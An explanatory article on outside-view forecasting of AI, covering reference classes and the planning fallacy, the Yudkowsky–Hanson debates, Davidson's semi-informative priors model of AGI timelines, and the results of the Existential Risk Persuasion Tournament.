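# Outside-View Forecasting of AI: Semi-Informative Priors and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

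## What is an outside view, and why is its use on AI disputed?

An outside view is a forecast based on how similar past cases turned out, setting aside the details of the case at hand. An inside view is a forecast based on the parts and causes of the particular case. Psychologists drew the distinction to explain why people misjudge their own projects, and researchers on political forecasting later used it too. Its use on AI is disputed because people disagree about which past cases AI resembles, or whether it resembles any. The dispute is older than two large efforts to apply the outside view to AI. Tom Davidson's 2021 report derives a probability of AGI (programs that do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost) from the history of other technologies. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, proven forecasters and domain experts gave numerical estimates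 of the danger from AI.

### The textbook committee

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assembled a team to write a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making for Israel's Ministry of Education. About a year in, as Kahneman recalls in *Beware the 'inside view'*, he asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. The estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished, and that the others he could recall had taken seven to ten years. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. Fox had known all this when he made his own estimate, which fell within the same optimistic range. The team continued and finished after eight years, but the book was never used.

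The other curriculum teams are a reference class, the set of past cases to which a forecaster compares a new one. Their 40 percent failure rate is a base rate, the frequency of an outcome within that class. The team's two-year guess was an inside view, extrapolated from the two chapters it had already written. The team had no way to foresee the divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic problems to come. Kahneman treats the base rate as a starting point. For example, someone guessing the height of a woman in New York should begin with the city's average for women, then raise the guess on learning that her son plays center for his school's basketball team.

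Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke, and says the method gives a rough idea of the answer "if the reference class is properly chosen". In an earlier telling, which the blog post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* (2007) reproduces, nobody at the textbook meeting questioned whether Fox's statistics were relevant. With AI, most of the argument is about whether the reference class is properly chosen.

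Psychologists call the team's mistake the planning fallacy, which is believing that your own project will go to plan while knowing that most similar projects ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their theses. Their best guesses averaged 33.9 days, but they took 55.5 days on average. Even when the students imagined everything going as badly as it could, their predictions averaged only 48.6 days. In a later experiment, the bias disappeared among participants told to connect relevant past experiences with their predictions. This is direct evidence for the outside view, though the participants were predicting familiar kinds of task, which suit the method. Buehler and colleagues also noted that past experiences can seem so different from one another that a person cannot tell which to use.

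### What superforecasters do with base rates

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, studied the question in world politics. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) summarizes his first study, which gathered about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. The experts had trouble beating even simple statistical models. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a competition in which five university teams assigned probabilities to hundreds of geopolitical questions. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won every year.

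IARPA scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities and what happened, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 80 percent to an event that then occurs scores (1 − 0.8)² + (0 − 0.2)² = 0.08. If the event doesn't occur, the score is 1.28. At the end of each year the project named the top 2 percent of its volunteers superforecasters and put them on teams together. If their scores had been luck, they should have slipped back toward the average. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that their accuracy stayed high year after year. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) estimates that roughly 70 percent of individual superforecasters kept the title from one year to the next, which implies some regression to the mean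 but also a lot of skill.

Superforecasters typically start from a base rate and then adjust it. Econlib's *Outside First* (2015) quotes an example from *Superforecasting*, Tetlock's book with the journalist Dan Gardner. Asked whether a family called the Renzettis owns a pet, a superforecaster first looks up the share of American households that own one, about 62 percent, and then adjusts that figure using what he knows about the Renzettis. Superforecasters look for comparisons even when an event seems unique. An excerpt on Farnam Street gives the example of the hunt for the fugitive Joseph Kony.

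There is some evidence that this habit helps. The project asked trained forecasters to tag their explanations with the principles they had used. Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, notes that only the use of comparison classes had a significant positive correlation with accuracy. The tags were self-reported, and the questions mostly concerned events less than a year away. Kokotajlo accepted that such results were not direct evidence about long-range questions on AI. He still recommended using the outside view far more than comes naturally, though two years later he had doubts about this advice.

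### Yudkowsky and Hanson in 2005

The argument about AI began well before the tournaments. In October 2005, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated it on the extropy-chat mailing list. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) argued that there is no outside view of when AI will arrive, because the method requires data that are close to independent and identically distributed, meaning repeated draws from the same unchanging source. Data on past curriculum projects come close enough to this. For AI, he thought, people have only analogies, which they tend to pick after deciding what the result should be.

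Hanson thought this far too strict, and proposed using claims of uniqueness as a reference class. A forecaster would collect cases in which someone predicted an event and said that nothing existing was similar to it, then count how many of those events happened and how long they took. This would give a useful estimate for a new event of that kind, even to someone who knew nothing else about it, and a regression could include other features of the predictions.

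Yudkowsky objected that Hanson already had a good idea of what the reference class would contain when he chose it. He asked why Hanson shouldn't use all predictions about technology instead, or all predictions by people whose names end in N. There was also no ready-made list of instances, so whoever compiled one would have to judge what counted, and would probably remember the successes or failures that suited their thesis. A real outside view, he argued, is quick and easy because the forecaster just looks up what happened the last dozen times someone tried pretty much the same thing.

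Hanson (2005), in a reply under the same title, conceded that leaving out cases because of how they would change the result can bias it. But he thought inside views are so often bad that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement, just as simple linear models often beat sophisticated human intuition. He also quoted a warning from Kahneman and Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), whose theme is that decision makers treat their problems as unique and neglect the statistics of the past.

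Neither man offered any data on such predictions to test Hanson's idea. Several people could test it by compiling the list independently. If they reached similar fractions, the worry about selective memory would mostly go away, but it would still be unclear why anyone should prefer this class to the others.

### Sleep, candles and homework

Yudkowsky recommended the outside view for ordinary projects. His post *Planning Fallacy* tells readers to ask how long similar projects took and to ignore whatever seems special about their own. *The Outside View's Domain* (Yudkowsky, 2008) tries to identify where that advice stops working, through a dialogue between Plato and an invented opponent, Phaecrinon. Plato argues, as in the *Phaedo*, that waking comes from sleep and sleep from waking, so life must likewise come from death, and souls must survive. Phaecrinon objects that life and death are different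 from waking and sleep. Plato replies that focusing on differences is the inside view, which research has shown to be inferior. Phaecrinon then asks why life should not be compared to candles instead, which burn down and do not light again the next day. Plato finds it self-evident that life is cyclical, but Phaecrinon does not, and neither has any way to persuade the other.

Phaecrinon argues that the right method depends on what people know. Engineers who understand their parts precisely can predict how something new will behave by reasoning about how it works, as the designers of the first Moon landing had to do to pick, in advance, one of the rare designs that would work. When many people have attempted the same task and tend to be optimistic about it, the record of past attempts is the better guide. Neither method works well for a poorly understood process that has no close parallels.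 Even then, Phaecrinon prefers to reason about how the process works, with wide uncertainty, because two people who do so are at least arguing about the same thing and may be able to test it.

Plato also makes two good points. A bad estimate can still be the best available, as when someone who has only ever watched humans sleep has to guess how a cat sleeps. And if forecasters may argue about which reference class applies, every manager of a late software project will claim to belong to a special one. Phaecrinon fairly replies that such managers are fools, but his reply doesn't include a rule for telling a sound exception from an excuse. One commenter suggested splitting the AI question in two, because the outside view is poorly suited to predicting how powerful AI can be but better suited to predicting how far one person or a small team will get toward building it. The commenter's answer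 to the second question was "very little".

A second post, *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky, 2010), criticized a particular use of the term. It replied to *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable*, in which a user called taw on the discussion site Less Wrong put belief in the Singularity in the class of beliefs in the coming of a new world. Yudkowsky takes "Singularity" to mean an explosive growth in machine intelligence. Taw gave the class a success rate of 0 percent. Yudkowsky responded by proposing other classes alongside it, and called the resulting game "reference class tennis".

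| Who chose the class | Reference class | Past cases | Implication for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| taw | Beliefs in the coming of a new world | Failed prophecies | No Singularity |
| Hanson | Jumps to a faster mode of growth | Animal brains, humans, farming, industry | A new mode that doubles every one to two weeks |
| Yudkowsky | Huge changes in how optimization works | The origin of life, the start of human design | Forecasts of "more of the same" will look far too cautious |

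Hanson's row is based on figures for past growth. The human population doubled about every 230,000 years under hunting and every 860 under farming, and the industrial economy went from doubling every 58 years to every 15. So an outside view need not be cautious. But only the outcome would show which reference class was right, too late for the forecast to be useful.

Yudkowsky contrasted this with predicting when a student will finish homework. Suppose a student planned to finish three assignments 10, 9 and 10 days early, but finished them 1, 1 and 2 days early, and now plans to finish the next one 8 days early. On his view, a forecaster with many such records should predict one day early and ignore the student's reasons for expecting better, because the new case is as similar to the old ones as they are to each other. Four growth modes spread over more than 500 million years don't meet that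 condition. Yudkowsky objected most to people who cried "Outside view!" about AI and treated further argument as a vice, on the strength of experiments about essays and Christmas shopping.

Hanson objected in the comments that he had engaged with Yudkowsky's arguments at length and had never tried to end the discussion. He saw the two views as ends of a continuum. Outside views use abstractions that are close to the surface and have proved useful in many settings, while inside views use more internal abstractions and longer chains of inference. He doubted that "intelligence" and "self-improving" were well grounded. Yudkowsky agreed that Hanson did not usually halt conversations, but insisted that one of Hanson's posts had. Another commenter extended the evidence well beyond homework by citing Tetlock's foreign-affairs experts, who had plenty of inside knowledge but generally predicted less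 accurately than simple linear models. Yudkowsky had not yet read Tetlock's book, and said he would be suspicious of any model built in retrospect.

One commenter argued that a perfect reasoner would use all the evidence, so ignoring some of it makes sense only to correct a bias, and anyone who recommends doing so should show that the bias is present. Evidence that people are optimistic about deadlines does not show that they are optimistic about AI. Another commenter countered that if the data are too thin for a reference class, they are probably too thin for any other kind of reasoning, since smart people with good inside-view reasons have predicted the future very badly. This is a serious problem for anyone with a confident inside view, but less of one for the "weak, vague predictions" that Yudkowsky said he wanted to make.

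### One name for many methods

Kokotajlo (2021) thought the concept was doing more harm than good among people who discuss AI. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, he listed from memory what he had heard people call an outside view. The list included reference-class forecasting, which as far as he could tell was all the term had originally meant. It also included extrapolating a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to surveys or markets, adjusting an estimate to offset a suspected bias, and distrusting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. A model of AI timelines by the researcher Ajeya Cotra appeared both on this list and on his list of things people call inside views.

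He objected that people were using the tournaments' results, which support the use of reference classes, to justify hunches. He felt that only about 20 percent of uses of the term "outside view" involved a reference class, and he cited Davidson's work, which included a dataset, as one that did. He wanted people to drop the phrase permanently and name the method they were using. For example, they would call a comparison with few cases or loose similarities an analogy.

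A later reviewer liked Kokotajlo's post but disagreed with its main point, that people should taboo the term "outside view". The reviewer argued that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", yet those words are still worth having. Tabooing a word was supposed to mean setting it aside briefly to recall what it was for. The reviewer thought that treating the taboo as a permanent ban had done harm, because people who invoked it had tended to make conversations worse. The reviewer preferred that speakers pause and consider a more specific term. Kokotajlo found that sensible but stood by his stronger version. He replied that some people had reported that the slogan helped, and he suggested a poll. The evidence on both sides is therefore anecdotal. Both positions lead to much the same practical advice, which is that anyone who claims an outside view should be ready to name the reference class.

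### Three questions for any outside-view forecast of AI

These disputes leave three separate questions to ask, and a forecast can do well on one and badly on another.

1. Does the choice of class decide the answer? The test is to swap in other defensible classes and see how far the forecast moves. Between taw's class and Hanson's it moved from no Singularity at all to an economy that doubles in a fortnight or less.
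2. Are the past cases similar enough? Yudkowsky wanted them to resemble the new case as closely as they resemble each other. Hanson would settle for much less, so long as the result beats intuition.
3. Has the forecaster shut out evidence about AI itself? Superforecasters start from a base rate and let the particulars move it. Taw wanted the base rate to settle the matter.

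## How does a semi-informative prior turn history into a probability of AGI?

A semi-informative prior starts from what history suggests about how hard AGI would be to build, then adjusts for the fact that nobody has built it yet. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. Once a year, this person learns how many researchers and how much computing power the field is using, and whether AGI exists. Davidson estimates that, at the start of 2021, this person should give AGI about an 8 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2036. He chose 2036 because Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker where Davidson worked, had written in 2016 that he saw more than a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within 20 years.

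### Laplace's rule and its flaw

Davidson begins with a formula that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen on each of N days. Laplace assumed that the sun has a fixed but unknown chance of rising each day, and that every value of this chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the outset. Updating on N sunrises then gives a probability of (N + 1)/(N + 2), which is 80 percent after three sunrises. This equals the fraction of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

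For AGI, each calendar year is a trial. Davidson counts from the end of 1956, so 64 trials had failed by the end of 2020. Adding the two imaginary observations makes one success in 66, so the chance for 2021 is 1/66. If 2021 fails, the chance for 2022 is 1/67, and so on. The chance that all sixteen years from 2021 through 2036 fail is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which cancels to 65/81. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is therefore 1 − 65/81, or about 20 percent.

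But the same rule gives a 50 percent chance of AGI in 1957, the first year of effort, because the only observations then are the two imaginary ones. Over the first ten years it gives 1 − 1/11, or 91 percent. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast, and Davidson argues that a rule whose early probabilities are this high still gives probabilities that are too high after 64 failures. The early figures also depend on the unit of time. If each trial is a month, the chance of success in the first ten years rises to 99 percent, because the rule gives the first trial a 50 percent chance of success no matter how short the trial is.

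### Four inputs and a formula

Davidson's repair is to let the forecaster choose four things that Laplace's rule, applied to AGI, had fixed:

- the first-trial probability, which he writes as 1/N (Laplace's is 1/2);
- the number of virtual successes, v, which sets how fast failures lower the estimate (Laplace's is 1);
- the regime start-time, from which failures count;
- the trial definition, such as a calendar year.

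To derive the formula, suppose the forecaster starts with v successes among vN imaginary observations, so the chance of success on the first trial is 1/N. After n real failures, there are still v successes, now among vN + n observations. The chance of success on the next trial is therefore v/(vN + n), which simplifies to 1/(N + n/v).

In Davidson's central calendar-year case, N is 300 and v is 1. After 64 years without AGI, the chance of AGI in 2021 is 1/364. The chance of no AGI from 2021 through 2036 is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379, which equals 363/379. So the chance of AGI by 2036 is 1 − 363/379, or about 4.2 percent.

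Past failure lowers the probability surprisingly little. Before any research had been done, the same inputs would have given a 5.1 percent chance of AGI in the first sixteen years, so 64 years of failure lowered the sixteen-year chance by less than one percentage point. Under Laplace's rule, the same failures cut it from 94 percent to 20. A person who already expected AGI to take centuries learns little from a few failed decades. Davidson concludes that "we've tried for ages and failed" can't by itself justify a probability much below 5 percent. Anyone that sceptical must have thought AGI extremely hard before research began, or must be relying on evidence outside Davidson's model.

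One commenter on *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to the report, called this kind of prior "useless", arguing that a first trial is not clearly defined and has no sensible probability. The term is artificial, but Davidson can restate it in a form that people can debate without agreeing on what a first trial is. With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/N is the same as a 50 percent chance of success within the first N − 1 trials. So 1/300 means that, in 1956, AGI had a 50 percent chance of arriving within the next 299 years.

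Two of the other inputs matter less. One is the number of virtual successes, which Davidson prefers to set between 0.5 and 1 because values far outside that range produce odd updates. If the first-trial probability is 1/100, fifty failures should lower it noticeably, but they would cut it to 1/600 with 0.1 virtual successes and only to 1/105 with 10. Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who reviewed the report, linked this input to reference classes. If AGI clearly belonged to one class whose members were all about equally hard, a forecaster could be confident of its difficulty and use more virtual successes. If it were only loosely linked to several classes of mixed difficulty, the forecaster should use fewer. In the central case, halving the number of virtual successes from 1 to 0.5 lowers the result only from 4.2 to 3.6 percent.

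The start-time could in principle matter more. Counting from 5000 BC, on the view that people have been trying to automate their work since then, would add thousands of failures and lower the estimate to 0.2 percent. Davidson argues that an ancient year should count as only a small fraction of a trial, because it saw much less technological progress than a modern one. One such weighting counts the years from 5000 BC to 1956 as 139 trials in total, which gives an estimate of 3.1 percent.

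### Where 1/300 comes from

The remaining input, the first-trial probability, affects the result more than any other. Davidson estimates it from four reference classes. He chose them because he could get a usable number from each, and he doesn't claim they are the most relevant.

| Reference class | Davidson's reasoning | First-trial probability | How informative he finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Eleven successes took a median of 75 years | Above 1/3000; 1/300 on a conservative estimate, 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most |
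| Technologies that transform work and society | Two so far, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Other transformative technologies that fields were pursuing in 2020 | With ten under way, he expects fewer than 0.5 to arrive in a decade | Below 1/100, or 1/300 on a stricter assumption | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | AI Impacts' data on how long they stay open | About 1/170 | Least |

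The first class, which Davidson trusts most, has the most influence. *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, his shorter account of the work, gives examples such as nuclear physics. Physicists did not know about the strong nuclear force in 1930, but they had built an atomic bomb by 1945. Because a list of successes leaves out the fields that failed, Davidson gives AGI only a 25 percent chance within its first hundred years. That corresponds to 1/300, which is also his central figure.

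The estimate from the second class depends heavily on one assumption. Two transformations in about 10,000 years suggest an annual chance near 1/5000. Used as an upper bound, that figure would exclude every value Davidson considers reasonable. He assumes instead that the chance in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. Because modern progress is so much faster, this raises the bound almost fortyfold, to 1/130. The assumption is sensible, but two cases are too few to test it.

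Mathematical conjectures have the best data, but Davidson doubts that solving one is much like building AGI. None of the four reference classes is both well documented and clearly similar to AGI.

He combined the classes by judgment and settled on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100. The shorter account bases the lower end on about a 5 percent chance of AGI within the first 50 years. The range gives a 1.5 to 8.9 percent probability of AGI by 2036. Within the first class alone, going from the lower bound of 1/3000 to the optimistic 1/50 raises that probability from 0.5 to 12 percent. The forecast can therefore vary widely without a change of class, which matters when testing whether the choice of class decides the forecast.

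Nuño Sempere defended Laplace's rule in a comment on Davidson's forum post *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)* (2021). He pointed out that the Dartmouth organizers had proposed that ten men could make a significant advance in two months, so even odds at the start might not have seemed absurd. He also suspected Davidson of counting the same evidence twice. Davidson lowers the first-trial probability because AGI is "highly ambitious", then lowers the estimate again for the years of failure, but people may only know that AGI is highly ambitious because the first 65 years didn't produce it.

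Davidson answered that the early optimism was some reason to raise the first-trial probability, but not to 50 percent. Even his examples of quick and dramatic progress had taken more than 50 years on average, and they left out the failures. On double counting, he replied that people could have called AGI highly ambitious in 1956 because it would automate nearly all labor. But he conceded that knowing AGI had not arrived might have influenced his range, in which case the range was too conservative. Sempere's worry is hard to dismiss, because nobody choosing reference classes in 2020 could forget what had happened since 1956. If hindsight lowered the central figure from, say, 1/100 to 1/300, it halved the calendar-year forecast.

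### Counting researchers and computing power

A calendar year is a crude measure of effort, since some fields grow much faster than others. Davidson's second definition of a trial is a 1 percent increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far. He uses percentages because he is unsure how much work AGI will take, even to within an order of magnitude.

He justifies the definition with a growth model from the economist Charles Jones, in which the level of technology, A, increases at the rate δLA^φ. Here L is the number of researchers, δ is a constant, and φ, which is below 1, describes how past progress affects the productivity of new research. A is then proportional to total researcher-years raised to the power 1/(1 − φ), so a 1 percent increase in researcher-years always raises A by the same percentage. If each such rise in A is equally likely to produce AGI, then so is each 1 percent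 increase in researcher-years.

To convert this into calendar years, Davidson assumes that a typical research field grows 4.3 percent a year, the rate at which the number of American researchers grew from 1930 to 2014. For AI he uses about 11 percent, the growth rate of peer-reviewed papers over two decades. At that rate, each year of AI research counts as roughly two and a half ordinary years. The 64 years to 2020 then count as about 160 failures, and the next 16 years as about 40 new chances. The formula gives 1 − 459/499, or 8 percent. The forecast about doubles from 4.2 percent, rather than growing two and a half times, because faster growth adds failures as well as chances.

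The third definition of a trial is a 1 percent increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI system to date. To convert researcher-years into computing power, Davidson uses an analysis by OpenAI. It found that over seven years, better algorithms had cut the computing power needed for a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, by a factor of 44. That is about five and a half halvings, in a period when total researcher-years had roughly doubled. He therefore treats one doubling of researcher-years as worth about five doublings of computing power. He assumes that computing prices will fall a hundredfold by 2036, and that the most expensive training run will cost either $100 million or $100 billion. The probability of AGI by 2036 is about 7 percent under the lower spending assumption and about 12 percent under the higher one.

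His central estimate for this definition is higher, at 15 percent, because he averages in three models that use biology as a guide to how much computation AGI might need. One gives even odds of success by the time a training run uses as much computation as a human brain performs in its first 30 years. Another gives even odds by the time a run matches all the computation performed by animal nervous systems over the course of evolution. It starts counting failures only once a run could simulate a brain for two weeks, which excludes most of the failures. The last model spreads its probability evenly across the orders of magnitude between the two-week figure and the evolutionary one, reserving some for higher amounts. It gives the highest forecast of the three, 22 percent.

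These models fit poorly with the rest of the method. Davidson lists estimates of the computation needed for AGI among the inside-view evidence that his report sets aside, and he admits that using them departs somewhat from the report's spirit. He kept them because they broadly agreed with his other calculations. But the highest of his three central estimates relies least on the record of past technologies.

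### Mixing the models

Davidson gives each trial definition a starting weight and then updates the weights by Bayes' rule. Definitions that implied a higher probability of AGI before 2021 lose more weight. He also puts some weight on AGI being impossible, and that weight grows with each year without AGI.

Oddly, this adjustment can make a more optimistic starting point produce a more pessimistic forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives 20 percent to AGI being impossible and 80 percent to the calendar-year model with a first-trial probability of 1/100. That model gave a 61 percent chance of no AGI by 2020, so its weight falls to 71 percent and the weight on impossibility rises to 29 percent. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 71 percent of 8.9 percent, or 6.3 percent. Now suppose the forecaster uses Laplace's rule for the other 80 percent instead. The rule assigns such a high probability to early AGI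 that, after decades without it, impossibility ends up with more than 90 percent of the weight, and the chance of AGI by 2036 drops below 2 percent. Davidson used this example in his reply to Sempere as another reason to reject Laplace's rule.

His final forecasts come from three sets of inputs:

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability (calendar year) | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
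| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on computing power | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Weight on a late start-time | 0% | 15% | 80% |
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

He set the weights by intuition. The low column combines several cautious choices and the high column several bold ones, so he considers both fairly extreme. But the range between them isn't a statistical confidence interval, because he didn't derive it from a body of data.

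### Should there be a single number?

Joe Halpern, a computer scientist who reviewed the report, thought it the most serious attempt he had seen to estimate when AGI would arrive. He found its central estimate as reasonable as any other, but wouldn't have bet money on it. His main objection was to expressing this kind of uncertainty as a single probability. Someone who knows a coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about it may both say 50 percent, even though the first knows much more about the coin. Davidson loses this distinction when he blends his models into one figure. Halpern favored keeping a set of probability distributions, each with its own weight, and choosing the action that minimizes weighted regret, where regret is the gap between what an action yields and what the best action would have yielded.

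Davidson replied that he had started with the simplest version of the analysis, and that comparing decision rules would require listing possible actions and their payoffs. In his example, investing in AI safety research has a payoff of 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far off, while not investing has a payoff of 1 either way. AGI is far off under four of five equally weighted distributions and near under the fifth. Investing has an average payoff of 3/5, less than the 1 from not investing, so a person who maximizes expected payoff doesn't invest. But the largest possible regret is 1 from investing and 2 from not investing, so a person who minimizes their largest possible regret does invest.

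The two rules disagree here only because of the payoff Davidson chose. If the payoff from investing when AGI is near were above 5, both rules would favor investing, and if it were below 2, neither would. Halpern's point therefore matters most when the stakes are middling. A reader deciding what to do needs the spread of the models' probabilities as well as their average, though this doesn't show that the 8 percent average is wrong.

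Robin Hanson, who had defended even crude outside views against Yudkowsky on the extropy-chat mailing list, also reviewed the report. His *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020) opens by contrasting ideal mathematical papers, which state their assumptions up front, with others that scatter them and leave readers to find them. Davidson's interactive tool, which lets readers enter their own inputs, at least puts the main assumptions in one place.

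### If research is not a series of independent trials

The formula treats AI research like repeated draws from a lottery with fixed odds. Research builds on itself, and Halpern thought the report paid too little attention to this. If AGI needs three breakthroughs in sequence, a forecaster should recalculate the probability after each one. A hostile government could also change the odds.

Davidson agrees that the assumption is unrealistic but argues that it hardly affects the answer. He tried models in which AGI requires several separate achievements, each with its own unknown difficulty. These give very low chances in the early years, which is more believable than a peak in 1957. He then adjusted them to give the same chance of AGI over the first hundred years as his original model. In the central calendar-year case, the forecast for 2036 rose from 4.2 percent to 5.4 percent with two required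 achievements and to 6.9 percent with a hundred. Models in which the steps had to come in order agreed with the original within a factor of two after about 50 years. He concludes that the inputs affect the results much more than the mathematical form does, though he calls the argument inconclusive because he tested only a few alternatives.

The agreement depends on the fact that all these models account for AGI not existing yet, but not for how many of the steps remain. In the models, only one step might have been left in 2020. Knowing that several were unsolved would lower the probability, while knowing that most were done might raise it. Davidson deliberately left out such evidence to give readers a starting point they could adjust, much as a superforecaster adjusts a base rate.

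In defending the mathematics, Davidson also concedes a good deal to the reference-class objection. If the inputs drive the results, and the most important input comes from reference classes, then the choice of classes largely determines the forecast. Davidson guards against this by using some classes that raise the probability and others that lower it, and he says that other authors would have reached somewhat different probabilities. His reviewers suggested further classes, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the Moon. Of those four, people have achieved only the last. A forecaster who thought AGI belonged with these ambitions could use the same formula and get a much lower probability.

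## What did the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament find, and why did its two groups disagree?

Davidson based his forecast on reference classes he chose himself. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked 169 people for forecasts and explanations, and let them reason however they liked. After months of paid debate that hardly changed either group's views, AI experts rated human extinction from AI by 2100 about eight times as likely as superforecasters did.

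Tetlock and Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, applied for funding in 2021. The philosopher Toby Ord had recently published estimates of existential risks in *The Precipice*, and many people were citing them for lack of anything better. In Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger recalls that he and Tetlock could find no systematic survey of what a large group believed about such risks. They ran the tournament through what became the Forecasting Research Institute.

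### How to score a forecast for 2100

The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts who worked on AI, biological or nuclear risks, or on existential risk in general. Some of the institute's own summaries reverse these numbers, but one of them also lists 88 superforecasters as answering a question about AI, so there must have been more than 80.

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and covered 59 questions. As Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains, everyone first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters then discussed the questions with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. Next, the organizers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the combined teams debated again before members revised their individual forecasts. In the fourth stage, teams exchanged arguments with other teams.

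Ordinary scoring rules, such as the Brier score, need an outcome to compare with the forecast. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, partly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. The XPT therefore used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who predicted the others' forecasts most accurately scored best. The organizers call this skill intersubjective accuracy. Someone who put extinction from AI at 10 percent could still score well by predicting that the median superforecaster would forecast 0.38 percent. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), bonus payments rewarded people who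 predicted others well and wrote persuasive rationales.

Reciprocal scoring would be a good substitute for waiting until 2100 if people who predict other forecasters' answers well also predict events well. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, notes some evidence that high reciprocal scores are correlated with accuracy on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether the same is true of long-range questions. In the XPT, the forecasters with the best reciprocal scores were the least worried, and the five AI experts with the highest scores gave a median of 0.24 percent for extinction from AI by 2100, lower than the median for all superforecasters.

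Superforecasters' better reciprocal scores are weaker evidence for low risk than they look. Superforecasters outscored experts because they were better at predicting one another, while the two groups predicted the experts' answers about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community who have spent years discussing forecasts together, so they may already know one another's views. Also, anyone who assumes that others share their view will score better if that view is common.

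### What each group forecast

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000. These are the median forecasts:

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from AI by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
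| Catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The expert figures for AI come from about 30 AI specialists. Karger says the organizers spent roughly six months on definitions, because earlier estimates of "AI risk" had covered everything from annoyance to human extinction. But the definitions leave out a future in which people survive but permanently lose control to AI, so someone who mainly feared this could have given low answers to the questions about both extinction and catastrophe. Hadshar guessed that the organizers had chosen those two outcomes because they were easier to define.

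Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Despite the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk, both groups gave AI the largest share when the organizers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different risks.

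The groups also disagreed about when advanced AI would arrive. One question asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The median superforecaster gave this a 1 percent chance by 2030, against 9 percent for AI experts. By 2050 the figures were 20.5 and 46 percent. Across experts of all kinds, the median for 2030 was only 3 percent. Only five AI experts answered, so the gap between them and the superforecasters could easily have been much larger or smaller with a few different people.

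Participants also predicted when a single AI system would be able to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer expert questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median date was 2060 and the AI experts' was 2046.

The forecasts depended heavily on how the questions were worded. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 13 percent chance of AGI by 2070, which the survey defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor, or an equally profound transformation. This is much more cautious than their answers to the question about Bostrom. Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports that the median AI expert in the same survey gave a 15 percent chance that annual world output would jump by more than 15 percent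 in some year by 2070, but only a 5 percent chance that this would happen by 2100. If the experts were consistent, the second figure would be at least as high as the first, because any jump by 2070 is also a jump by 2100. Superforecasters made a smaller mistake of the same kind. The survey offered no reward for accuracy, but the errors are still a reason not to put much weight on the decimal places in any of these forecasts.

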